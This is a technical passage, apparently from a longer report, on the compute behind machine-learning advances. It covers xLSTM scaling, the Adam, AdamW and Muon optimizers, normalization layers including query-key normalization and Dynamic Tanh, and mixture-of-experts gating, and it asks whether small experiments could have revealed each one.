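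Experiments on short passages can also miss much of the Transformer's advantage, however much compute they use. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues, compared Transformers with LSTMs. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well as the Transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. A small model trained on long passages therefore has a chance to show the advantage.

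### Modern recurrent models

Recurrent networks have improved since 2017, partly by borrowing from the Transformer. In xLSTM, a design from a group that includes the LSTM's co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, the memory is a table of numbers instead of a list. In simplified form,

M_t = f_t × M_{t−1} + i_t × v_t k_tᵀ

output = M_t q_t

The q, k and v are queries, keys and values, as in attention. The gates in this version depend only on the current input, not on the network's previous output, so training can process many positions in parallel. The memory stays the same size however long the text is, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the text's length rather than to its square.

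Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared this design with a Transformer in 672 training runs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and the runs used 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. xLSTM reached a lower loss at every level of compute, probably because its memory updates take less compute than attention, which leaves more for a larger model. The best models of both types fall close to a single curve of loss against size, which supports this explanation. Most runs used passages of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention takes a lot of compute, and xLSTM's advantage grew with passage length.

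The result weakens any claim that recurrence is bad in itself. It doesn't contradict the comparison with older LSTMs, which lacked both the new memory and the parallel training. The result also calls for caution, because the developers of xLSTM ran the study and trained both designs with a recipe based on the one they had created for their own model. They measured loss but not performance on other tasks, such as finding a detail in a long document, where a memory of fixed size might be a handicap. They also compared xLSTM only with a standard Transformer, not with mixture-of-experts or hybrid models.

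Beck and colleagues write that xLSTM "outscales" Transformers, but their exponents slightly favor the Transformer. At 22 training tokens per parameter, the exponent is 0.050 for the Transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM. (They did not subtract a loss floor, so these numbers are not comparable with the 0.093 and 0.067 above.) The Transformer's exponent is also higher at the other four ratios where they report both. If the 0.003 difference is real, xLSTM's compute-equivalent gain would roughly halve between the smallest and largest runs. The table gives no error margins, and a difference this small could easily come from tuning.

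The runs took 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP in total, thousands of times as much as all the published runs in the original Transformer paper combined. xLSTM was already ahead in the smallest runs, so most of the compute went toward showing that it keeps its lead in larger models and with more data.

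## Adam and later optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that sets how far to move each parameter after each batch of examples. Most large language models of the past decade have used Adam or its close variant AdamW. Kingma and Ba introduced Adam in 2014, two and a half years before the Transformer, and tested it only on networks that were small even for 2014.

### From SGD to Adam

Every optimizer discussed here starts from the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that measures how steeply the loss rises as that parameter rises. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient g from one random batch of examples and moves every parameter θ in the opposite direction:

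θ ← θ − α × g

Here α is the learning rate. Momentum, a common improvement, replaces g with a running average of recent gradients, so their consistent components add up and their random ones largely cancel.

Adam keeps that average and adds another, of the squared gradient. For each parameter, step t computes

m_t = β₁ × m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) × g_t

v_t = β₂ × v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) × g_t²

m̂_t = m_t / (1 − β₁^t) and v̂_t = v_t / (1 − β₂^t)

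θ_t = θ_{t−1} − α × m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

Kingma and Ba recommend α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and a tiny ε to prevent division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. The bias correction in the third line compensates for this.

Suppose two parameters have gradients of 0.5 and 0.001 at the first step. SGD moves the first parameter 500 times as far as the second. With Adam, the first parameter has m = 0.05 and v = 0.00025. The correction turns these into 0.5 and 0.25, so the parameter moves by 0.001 × 0.5 / √0.25 = 0.001. The second parameter also moves by 0.001. Without the correction, both steps would be about 3.2 times as large. If the first parameter's next gradient is −0.3, then m̂ is about 0.079 and v̂ is about 0.17, and the parameter moves by only 0.0002 because its two gradients have opposite signs. Adam's step therefore depends on how consistent a parameter's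 gradients are and hardly at all on their size.

Both parts have precedents. AdaGrad, from 2011, divides the gradient by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients, which helps with features that appear rarely. RMSProp, from 2012, uses a running average instead of a sum, without the bias correction.

### The tests of 2014

Kingma and Ba's main tests are small enough that their compute can be estimated with the counting rule. Logistic regression, the simplest model in the table, is a single-layer network.

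| Data | Model | Result for Adam | Compute for one pass over the data (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | logistic regression | about equal to SGD with momentum | 3 × 10^9 |
| IMDB film reviews | logistic regression | equal to AdaGrad, much faster than SGD with momentum | 1.5 × 10^9 |
| MNIST digits | two hidden layers of 1,000 units | faster than the other methods | 6 × 10^11 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | three convolutional layers and one layer of 1,000 units | marginally better than SGD with momentum | 1.4 × 10^13 |

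The IMDB figure assumes the usual 25,000 training reviews, and the CIFAR-10 figure assumes that the filters preserve the image's height and width. The CIFAR-10 network trained for 45 passes over the data, so one run took about 6 × 10^14 FLOP, a tenth of the compute for training a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. One H100 at 40% utilisation could finish the run in under two seconds. Kingma and Ba searched a dense grid of settings for each optimizer, but even 100 settings for each of three optimizers would have taken less than half of AlexNet's training compute.

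"Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization" also tested the bias correction on a small autoencoder. Training without the correction became unstable when β₂ was close to 1, as it needs to be when some features are rare.

It was hard to predict from these results that Adam would become the standard for language models. Adam barely beat SGD with momentum on image recognition, the most prominent use of deep learning at the time. The tests also compared how fast the training loss fell, not how well the networks did on new examples. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, recall that SGD with momentum had the better reputation for accuracy on unseen data, and that until about 2018 researchers used Adam mostly for speed runs and quick comparisons. A disadvantage on unseen data matters less for large language models, which see most of their training text only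 once or a few times and so have little chance to memorise it.

With hindsight, the film reviews were the best clue. Each review was represented as a list of which of 10,000 common words it contained. Most words are missing from most reviews, so most parameters rarely received a gradient. This was the only test in which SGD fell far behind, but AdaGrad did as well as Adam, so the test favoured adaptive step sizes in general. Adam stood out because it kept up with the best method on both words and images.

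### An error in the proof, and AdamW

Kingma and Ba also offered a proof that Adam's average loss approaches that of the best fixed parameters on convex problems, which have no separate valleys to get stuck in. In 2018 Reddi and colleagues pointed out an error in it. One step multiplies the squared distance from the best parameters by the change in √v̂/α at each update, sums these products, and then replaces every distance with the largest possible one. This gives a valid upper bound only if √v̂/α never falls, but it can fall when recent gradients are smaller than earlier ones, even though the proof shrinks α over time.

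The error probably had little effect on Adam's adoption. The theorem never applied to neural networks, whose loss is not convex, as Kingma and Ba acknowledged. People used Adam because it worked in experiments.

AdamW, by Loshchilov and Hutter, fixes a practical problem with weight decay, a technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. People had implemented it in Adam by adding λ × θ to the gradient, where λ sets the strength of the decay. Adam then divided this term by √v̂ along with everything else. If λ is 0.001 and two parameters both equal 1, but their values of √v̂ are 1 and 0.01, the first shrinks by 0.001α and the second by 0.1α. AdamW applies the decay separately, so that both shrink by 0.001α:

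θ ← θ − α × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − α × λ × θ

This changes one line of code, but by Barnett's count the experiments behind it used about as much compute as training one big Transformer in 2017.

### Why Adam beats SGD on text

The Transformer's inventors used Adam from the start, and some later researchers reported that they could not train Transformer language models with SGD. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) traces much of Adam's advantage to rare words. Under gradient descent, the loss falls more slowly on rare words than on common ones.

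In a simple linear model, the average gradient that trains the model to predict a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurs. If one word makes up 1 in 20 tokens and another 1 in 100,000, gradient descent initially learns the second about 5,000 times more slowly. Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, which removes much of this difference in speed.

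Kunstner and colleagues reproduced the effect in image networks and linear models by using data in which some classes are much rarer than others, so seeing it requires neither a language model nor much compute. The effect in the IMDB test was somewhat different, because the rare words were inputs and the model predicted only whether a review was positive. Nobody in 2014 could therefore have inferred the later result directly from that test.

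Rare words may not fully explain Adam's advantage over SGD. Srećković and colleagues describe other work that attributes the advantage to the Transformer's structure. The loss curves so much more sharply in some layers than in others that no single learning rate suits them all. Adam also beat SGD on image Transformers. An older theory, that text produces unusually noisy gradients and Adam handles noise better, now looks weak. Kunstner and colleagues found in earlier work that Adam's advantage remains when every update uses the entire dataset, which eliminates sampling noise.

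### A gap that small batches hide

Srećković and colleagues looked for settings in which SGD does well, whereas most studies of this question look for settings in which it does badly. They trained a 160-million-parameter Transformer on 1.3 billion tokens with each optimizer, tuning the learning rate and momentum. Each run took about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or less than an hour on one H100.

With batches of 64 passages of 512 tokens, SGD about matched Adam. The gap widened at 256 passages and again at 1,024. Since the total amount of text was fixed, the largest batches allowed only a sixteenth as many updates as the smallest. Adam made enough extra progress per update to compensate, while SGD did not. SGD was slow with large batches, but it often caught up when it had more updates. In a run with a 1-billion-parameter model, batches of 16 passages and 850,000 updates, SGD finished ahead of Adam.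 That run took five days on one A100 (Nvidia's chip before the H100).

Small experiments can therefore miss Adam's advantage. A researcher with one GPU and little memory would naturally use small batches and, after tuning SGD properly, might conclude that Adam offers nothing. Seeing the advantage would require larger batches, which one GPU can imitate without extra compute by adding up gradients over several smaller batches before each update.

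Batch size also affects how to interpret the scaling evidence. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of various sizes with SGD and with AdamW and found little difference in how fast the loss fell with compute. This suggests that the gain from Adam is scale-invariant, and they estimate it at less than a factor of 2. But their batches held 128 passages of 128 tokens, or about 16,000 tokens, which is within the range where Srećković and colleagues found that SGD does well. As mentioned earlier, they could hardly scale up SGD with larger batches. The result therefore supports a constant gain at a small, fixed batch size, but doesn't show whether the gain stays constant when batches grow with the model.

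In practice, batches do grow with scale, because a run spread over thousands of chips needs enough examples to keep all of them busy. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million tokens, according to *Dion* (2025), which makes about a million updates. With batches of 16,000 tokens, the same run would need nearly a billion. SGD might reach the same loss per FLOP with batches that small, but the updates must happen in sequence, so the run would take too long to be practical. Adam's practical value has therefore probably grown with scale, even if its compute-equivalent gain at a fixed batch size has not.

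### Speed-ups over a tuned AdamW

Researchers have proposed many replacements for AdamW and have often claimed that they train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them against AdamW in models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It measured speed-up as the number of training tokens AdamW would need to reach the new optimizer's loss, divided by the number the new optimizer used. At a fixed model size, this ratio is the compute-equivalent gain, ignoring the computation done by the optimizer itself.

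Much of the claimed progress came from weak baselines. Several earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from GPT-3. For a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped. After this tuning, no optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

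The best optimizers' speed-up over AdamW fell from 1.3–1.4 times at 130 million parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, they no longer improved benchmark scores. AdamW averaged 67.15 and Muon, one of the fastest optimizers, averaged 66.98. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with 20 training tokens per parameter. Training on more data, however, increased the speed-up, at least up to 160 tokens per parameter.

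The smallest models trained on 20 tokens per parameter took about 2 × 10^18 FLOP per run, while the largest run took about 1.4 × 10^21. A laboratory that could train only the smallest models would have overestimated the benefit. It could also have misranked the optimizers by stopping early, since their loss curves sometimes crossed late in training, as the learning rate fell.

### Muon and the dispute over scaling its settings

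Adam treats a layer's parameters as a list of unrelated numbers, but they form a matrix, which stretches some combinations of inputs more than others. Muon works with the whole matrix. It takes the momentum M, which we can write as

M = U Σ Vᵀ

where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ lists the strength of the update along each direction. Muon sets all the strengths to 1 and updates the parameters with U Vᵀ. If M has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0.9), for example, its strengths are about 1.95 and 0.05. Adam's first step with these gradients would move all four parameters equally, and the weak direction would disappear from the update. Muon's update has rows of about (0.05, 1) and (1, −0.05), in which both directions count equally. An exact calculation of U and V would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications.

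Jordan and colleagues developed Muon in 2024 in contests to train small networks as quickly as possible. Moonshot then scaled it up for its Moonlight model and reported that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW, with no decline in this advantage between 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Over nearly the same range, Wen and colleagues found a much smaller gain that shrank as models grew.

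Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They tuned Muon and two related optimizers, SOAP and Shampoo, at 190 million parameters, then transferred the settings to models with up to 1.4 billion using a version of μP, the scaling rules described earlier, and weight decay proportional to 1/width. All three optimizers kept a speed-up of about 1.4× over an AdamW baseline tuned with the same care. When the learning rate and weight decay were held constant instead, the advantage quickly vanished as the models grew. When both were scaled as 1/width, which works well for AdamW, Muon's speed-up fell below 1.1× at the largest size.

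If the scaling exponent is 0.05, a mistake in the settings that raises Muon's loss by just 1.2% reduces a true gain of 1.4 to a measured gain of 1.1.

Wen and colleagues may have made a mistake of this kind. At 1.2 billion parameters they predicted the settings from smaller models, but they checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. They also let AdamW's weight decay vary with scale, while for Muon they adjusted only the learning rate. However, Qiu and colleagues trained on only 20 tokens per parameter and did not go beyond 1.4 billion parameters either. A steady gain of about 1.4 in this range seems more likely, but a modest decline would not be surprising.

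Batch size also complicates this comparison. Wen and colleagues note that a concurrent benchmark by Semenov and colleagues ranked Muon below two variants of Adam. They attribute the difference largely to the benchmark's small batches, which were 20,000 to 100,000 tokens in its most carefully tuned experiments, compared with at least 400,000 in their own. As with Adam and SGD, a team with few GPUs might get the wrong ranking for reasons that have little to do with total compute.

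### Muon in large models

To make Muon work for Moonlight, Moonshot had to add AdamW's weight decay and adjust the update size for each parameter matrix, according to *MuonAll* (2025). Moonlight has 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and was trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, which took about 10^23 FLOP.

In still larger runs, attention scores also grew out of control. For Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, Moonshot used MuonClip, a variant of Muon that limits these scores. K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss, and GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 have also used Muon (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026, lists the adopters). The contests were enough to find a useful method, but not to make it safe for a run that costs millions of dollars. Developers of these models usually still use AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer and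 other parameters that are not ordinary hidden matrices.

The most direct test of the pessimistic forecast for large models is Nvidia's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026). It compared Muon, SOAP and AdamW in models with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, on subsets of one and three trillion tokens. Even on the smaller subset, one run of the largest model takes about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW, and they still trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, at which AdamW got worse. This does not quite refute the prediction that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters, because Khona and colleagues used far more data per parameter and much larger batches, both of which probably favour Muon. But their setup is closer to frontier training than the one in the prediction.

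SOAP also had a problem at large batch sizes. The loss spiked with the standard version because the statistics used to rescale the gradient lagged behind the gradient. Khona and colleagues removed the spikes by updating the statistics at every step and estimating them differently.

Small experiments can also make Muon look worse than it is. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares it with AdamW on two small language models and two image Transformers. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs with equal data, but AdamW did better on language with equal training time, because Muon's update step took over half of that time. Muon does its matrix arithmetic once per update, regardless of how many tokens are in the batch, so this step takes a smaller share of the computation when batches are large. In theory, the overhead would be about 0.5% for a run like Llama 3 405B. *Dion* adds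 that this figure assumes no chip repeats another's work, which existing implementations could not achieve in early 2025. Khona and colleagues have since built an implementation that spreads whole layers across chips.

Pretraining loss may also be the wrong measure for comparing optimizers. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with each optimizer and then fine-tuned them, meaning that they trained them further on a narrower task. After fine-tuning, the Muon models did better when pretraining data was limited, but the AdamW models overtook them once there was enough data. Larger models reached that point at a lower ratio of tokens to parameters. Li and colleagues link the reversal to the gap between the correct token's score and the other tokens' scores, relative to the spread among the wrong ones. This relative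 gap affects how well a model withstands the changes that fine-tuning makes. They prove a version of this only for a simplified linear memory. If the pattern holds at frontier scale, a team that chose its optimizer by testing small models would pick Muon and end up with a worse fine-tuned model, even if Muon gave lower pretraining loss at every size.

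## Normalization layers

Normalization layers rescale the signals inside a network, whereas Adam rescales the updates to its parameters. The residual networks of 2015 used batch normalization, introduced earlier that year, and the Transformer used layer normalization, introduced in 2016. Most large language models now use a simpler version of layer normalization called RMSNorm.

### Three formulas

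Batch and layer normalization both compute

y = γ × (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of a group of numbers that includes x, and ε is a tiny constant, as in Adam. The learned parameters γ and β let the network restore the original scale if that helps. In batch normalization, the group is one unit's outputs for all the examples in a batch. In layer normalization, it is all the units' outputs for a single token. RMSNorm also works on a single token, but it leaves out the mean and β:

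y = γ × x / √(mean of x² + ε)

Suppose four units produce (9, 3, 3, 1) for some token, with γ = 1 and β = 0. The mean is 4 and the variance is (25 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 9, so layer normalization subtracts 4, divides by 3 and returns (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1). The mean of the squares is 25, so RMSNorm divides by 5 and returns (1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2). Both results would be the same if the four outputs were ten times as large. If the numbers were instead one unit's outputs for four images, batch normalization would do the same calculation as layer normalization does here.

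Batch normalization makes each example's output depend on the rest of the batch, so a trained network has to use stored averages instead of the batch's own statistics. It also does not work for training with a batch of one, as *Normalization Propagation* (2016) points out. Layer normalization avoids both problems.

RMSNorm mainly saves time. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), its inventors found that subtracting the mean in layer normalization did little for quality but took noticeable computation. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) reports nearly identical losses for a 64-million-parameter language model with layer normalization (3.631) and with RMSNorm (3.635). By Barnett's count, the experiments that introduced RMSNorm took 1.37 × 10^20 FLOP, a little over three times the total for the Transformer paper's published runs.

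### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, first tested their method on MNIST digits. Their network had three hidden layers of 100 units and trained for 50,000 steps on batches of 60 images:

6 × 99,400 parameters × 60 × 50,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP

One H100 could in principle do that in about five milliseconds. With batch normalization, the network learned faster and reached a higher test accuracy. The test somewhat favoured batch normalization because the network's units used the sigmoid function, which flattens out for large inputs and then passes back almost no correction. Many networks already avoided this problem with ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

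Ioffe and Szegedy then added batch normalization to a version of Google's Inception image network, which did use ReLU. Their description of its layers implies about 1.9 billion multiply-adds per image, and each batch had 32 images. The table gives the compute each version needed to match the original network's accuracy on ImageNet.

| Network | Steps to 72.2% accuracy | Compute (FLOP) | Best accuracy |
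|---|---|---|---|
| Original Inception | 31.0 million | 1.2 × 10^19 | 72.2% |
| Batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 5 × 10^18 | 72.7% |
| With other changes and 5 times the learning rate | 2.1 million | 8 × 10^17 | 73.0% |
| With other changes and 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 1.0 × 10^18 | 74.8% |

The paper's best-known claim, that batch normalization needs 14 times fewer steps, comes from comparing the first and third rows. Batch normalization alone accounts for a factor of 2.3. The other changes included removing dropout, weakening weight decay, distorting the images less and shuffling them more thoroughly. Some of the remaining gain is also due to batch normalization, because the original network's parameters diverged at five times its learning rate. But Ioffe and Szegedy did not report results for the original network with only the other changes, so the compute-equivalent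 gain from batch normalization could be anywhere from about 2 to 14.

A later experiment shows that a small run could reveal the benefit of batch normalization even with a reasonably tuned baseline. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues trained a VGG-type image network on CIFAR-10 for *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). With learning rates chosen for good training performance, the network reached 83% test accuracy with batch normalization and 80% without. If it was about the size of a standard 16-layer VGG, each run took roughly 4 × 10^15 FLOP, less than 1% of AlexNet's training compute.

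### The dispute over why it works

Ioffe and Szegedy designed their method to reduce what they called internal covariate shift. During training, the distribution of a layer's inputs keeps changing because the layers before it are also being updated. They argued that having to adjust to these changes slows training, and that fixing the mean and variance of each layer's inputs should speed it up. In their MNIST test, the method made the inputs to a typical unit much more stable.

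To test this explanation, Santurkar and colleagues added shift by injecting random noise after each batch normalization layer. The noise's mean and variance changed at every step. This made the inputs to later layers less stable than in a network without normalization, yet the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the one without.

They also measured shift by how much a layer's gradient changes after the earlier layers are updated, which is more closely tied to learning. Batch normalization left this shift about the same or increased it. In a 25-layer linear network without normalization, the gradient hardly changed. With batch normalization, the gradients before and after the update were almost unrelated, but the network trained far better.

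This is strong evidence against the original explanation. But the same noise completely prevented the network without normalization from training, so batch normalization might help networks tolerate shift even if it does not reduce it.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss surface smoother. A gradient gives the best direction only at the current point. On a rough surface, that direction is soon wrong, and a large step can increase the loss. In their measurements, batch normalization greatly reduced how much the gradient changed along a step, by a factor of nearly 100 early in training. A smoother surface would explain why higher learning rates work with batch normalization.

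They also proved a related result for a single layer. Let g be the list of gradients for one unit's outputs on a batch of m examples, ĝ the same list after adding batch normalization, and x̂ the normalized outputs. Then

|ĝ|² ≤ (γ²/σ²) × (|g|² − m × (mean of g)² − (g · x̂)² / m)

The two subtracted terms arise because adding the same amount to all m outputs, or stretching them around their mean, no longer affects the loss, so the gradient loses its components in those directions. The factor in front helps only if σ is larger than γ, and they report that σ tends to be large in practice.

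Other ways of scaling the outputs worked about as well, including some that made the distributions less stable than in a network without normalization. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that the benefit of batch normalization might be "somewhat serendipitous".

Several later explanations may also be partly right. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes the faster training to separating the length of a unit's weight vector from its direction. Ioffe and Szegedy had already noticed that doubling all of a layer's weights leaves the normalized output unchanged and halves the gradient, so a layer automatically takes smaller steps as its weights grow.

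*Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes another explanation, which applies to residual networks. Early in training, batch normalization makes the signal mostly follow the shortcuts, so a deep network behaves like a shallow one. For example, if each normalized block adds a signal with variance 1, the sum has a variance of about 50 after 50 blocks, and the next block contributes only about 2% of the total.

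Ioffe and Szegedy therefore found a lasting method through a small experiment, without a correct theory. Internal covariate shift gave them a reason to try normalization, but they would have got the same results with a different reason or none. They also learned an important detail from early experiments, in which the model blew up when they calculated the normalization separately from the gradient step. This case suggests that the innovation came more from trial than from insight. If it is typical, researchers who can run many small experiments can make progress even when they misunderstand why their methods work.

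### Placement before or after each block

Small experiments were enough to show that normalization helps, but they could easily miss where to put it. The original Transformer normalizes after each residual addition, while GPT-2 and most later language models normalize before each block:

after: x_new = Norm(x + F(x))

before: x_new = x + F(Norm(x))

In the first version, the direct path from early to late layers passes through every normalization. Suppose that at the start of training F(x) has the same variance as x and is uncorrelated with it. The sum then has twice the variance, so each normalization divides the early signal by √2. About 1.6% of the signal remains on the direct path after the 12 blocks of the 2017 model's encoder, and about a billionth after 60 blocks. In the second version, the direct path passes on the whole signal, but the sum keeps growing, which is the problem Attention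 Residuals tries to fix.

This calculation is simplified, but it suggests that depth matters more here than compute. A researcher who tried both placements in a six-layer model might see little reason to prefer either. A narrow model with many layers would probably reveal the problem with little compute, as small, deep networks did for residual connections. HybridNorm, which failed to train at 3 billion parameters in the Tencent tests, normalizes after the addition in part of each block.

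### Normalizing queries and keys

Large models can also fail because their attention scores grow out of control, the problem that MuonClip addressed in Kimi K2. Doubling the magnitude of the queries and keys quadruples the scores, and learning breaks down once nearly all the attention weight goes to one token. Google researchers had this problem with a 22-billion-parameter vision Transformer and fixed it by applying layer normalization to the queries and keys before multiplying them. With γ = 1 and β = 0, no score can then exceed 8 if each query and key has 64 entries.

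Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced this failure in small models. They trained language models at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Without query-key normalization, small models also diverged if the learning rate was high enough, and larger models diverged at lower learning rates. A small model with an unusually high learning rate can therefore stand in for a large model with an ordinary one. Query-key normalization also fixed the problem at small scale, and with it even a model of 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3.

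The smallest model had 2.4 million parameters, not counting the input and output layers. Each run used about 13 billion tokens and, by the counting rule, roughly 8 × 10^17 FLOP including the output layer, which is about 35 minutes on one H100 at 40% utilization. A small laboratory could have discovered the benefit of query-key normalization this way if it had known to raise the learning rate far above the best value, since small models trained at ordinary rates show little need for it.

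Wortsman and colleagues also predicted a training failure. They recorded the largest attention score at step 2,000 of 100,000 and fitted a curve to how it rose with model size. All the runs with scores above about 10,000 had diverged. They used the curve to predict that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed that level at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained one, it diverged, and its score was close to the predicted value.

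The same approach revealed a less familiar problem. As models and learning rates grew, the gradients shrank towards 10^−8, the usual value of ε in AdamW's update formula. At that size, ε dominates the formula's denominator and the parameters barely move. Lowering ε to 10^−15 improved the loss of the 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3. Wortsman and colleagues attribute the shrinking gradients partly to the final normalization layer, which divides the gradient by the size of the layer's input, and that input can grow in larger models.

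Small models have limits as stand-ins for large ones. Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence rather than sudden loss spikes, and they knew which quantities to watch. They found that sensitivity to the learning rate grew faster with depth than with width, so tests on a shallow model could be falsely reassuring. μP did not remove the need for query-key normalization at high learning rates.

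Developers have since applied the fix to image generators. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use RMSNorm on queries and keys to stabilise low-precision training, according to *Bug or Feature²*.

### Transformers without normalization

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted the inputs and outputs of layer normalization in trained networks and found S-shaped curves. About 99% of the values passed through almost in proportion, while the extreme ones shrank. They replaced the whole layer with Dynamic Tanh (DyT):

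y = γ × tanh(αx) + β

α is a single learned number for each layer, so the layer doesn't need to calculate a mean or variance. With α = 0.2, the earlier vector (9, 3, 3, 1) becomes about (0.95, 0.54, 0.54, 0.20). The small values are close to those RMSNorm gives, but the large one is smaller. (90, 30, 30, 10) becomes about (1, 1, 1, 0.96), which removes most of the differences. RMSNorm would give the same output for both vectors, whereas DyT has to learn a smaller α to preserve the differences in the second.

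Zhu and colleagues tested DyT in Llama models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. At every size, the training loss was within 0.01 of RMSNorm's and the benchmark averages were identical. By the counting rule, the largest run took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a lot for a paper that proposes a new layer. But all four models trained on 200 billion tokens, which is under three tokens per parameter for the largest, so the match with RMSNorm may not hold in a full training run.

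The best starting value of α also depended on the network's width, though hardly on its depth. It fell from 1.0 at width 1,024 to 0.2 in the attention layers and 0.05 elsewhere at width 8,192. A team that copied the value from a narrow model to a wide one might have wrongly concluded that DyT stops working at scale.

*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* found that DyT did better than layer normalization on a small dataset but worse on a larger one. With 64 million parameters and 1 million tokens, DyT had a validation loss of 6.82, compared with 9.38 for layer normalization. With 118 million tokens, the losses were 4.31 and 3.63. The normalized network had memorised the small dataset, while DyT's squashing made memorising harder. The study set α to 2.0, twice the highest value that Zhu and colleagues found best in language models, which may explain part of DyT's poor result on the larger dataset.

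Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, used image models to search for a better function than tanh. They chose Derf, which uses the error function, a similar S-shaped curve, and adds a learned shift. It raised ImageNet accuracy from 82.3% to 82.8% in one model and from 83.1% to 83.8% in a larger one. But Derf had a higher training loss than ordinary normalization in every comparison they ran, so they attribute its gains to better performance on new examples. That advantage, like SGD's, should matter less for large language models. In their one language test, with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, Derf only matched layer normalization.

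The optimizer can also change the result. *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (2026) tests these functions with Muon. DyT's loss was 0.59 higher than RMSNorm's at 125 million parameters and 0.22 higher at 1 billion, so here the smaller test made DyT look worse. In one layer of the larger model, 79% of Derf's inputs fell in the flat parts of its curve under Muon, compared with 9% under AdamW. The runs lasted only about 1,000 steps.

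*Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) reports that signals in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with DyT grew sharply at higher learning rates, and proposes a tanh-based replacement that stayed stable. The largest model in which DyT worked was about 70 times that size, and DyT's successors have not yet been tested at that scale.

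## Mixture-of-experts layers

An ordinary, or "dense", network uses every parameter to process every token, so doubling the parameters roughly doubles the compute. A mixture-of-experts layer instead contains many small networks, called experts, and a gate that sends each token to only a few of them. Adding experts gives the model more room to store what it learns, while the compute per token hardly changes.

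### How the gate chooses experts

The modern form of the layer comes from Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, published five months before the Transformer paper, which Noam Shazeer also co-wrote. For a token with vector x and experts E_1 to E_n, the layer computes

y = G_1(x) × E_1(x) + G_2(x) × E_2(x) + … + G_n(x) × E_n(x)

G(x) = softmax(top k of (x W + noise))

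The gate multiplies x by a learned matrix W to get one score per expert. It adds random noise, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to minus infinity. The softmax then gives the chosen experts weights that sum to 1 and the others a weight of exactly zero, so the network can skip them.

Suppose a layer has 64 experts of 1 million parameters each, and 2 of them are active for any token. If the two highest scores are 2 and 1, those experts get weights of 73% and 27%. The experts have 64 million parameters in total, but each token uses 2 million of them, plus about 33,000 in the gate if the token's vector has 512 entries. By the counting rule, training takes about 12 million FLOP per token, compared with 384 million for a dense layer of the same size. Using 128 experts would double the parameters and add less than 2% to the compute.

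### Keeping the experts equally busy

Without a correction, the gate soon sends nearly all tokens to the same few experts. An expert that gets more tokens early on trains faster, so the gate selects it even more often. Shazeer and colleagues add a term to the loss to counter this. They sum each expert's gate weights over a batch, divide the standard deviation of these totals by their mean, and penalise the square of that ratio. Experts with equal total weight can still receive very different numbers of tokens, so they add a second penalty of the same form to even out the token counts.

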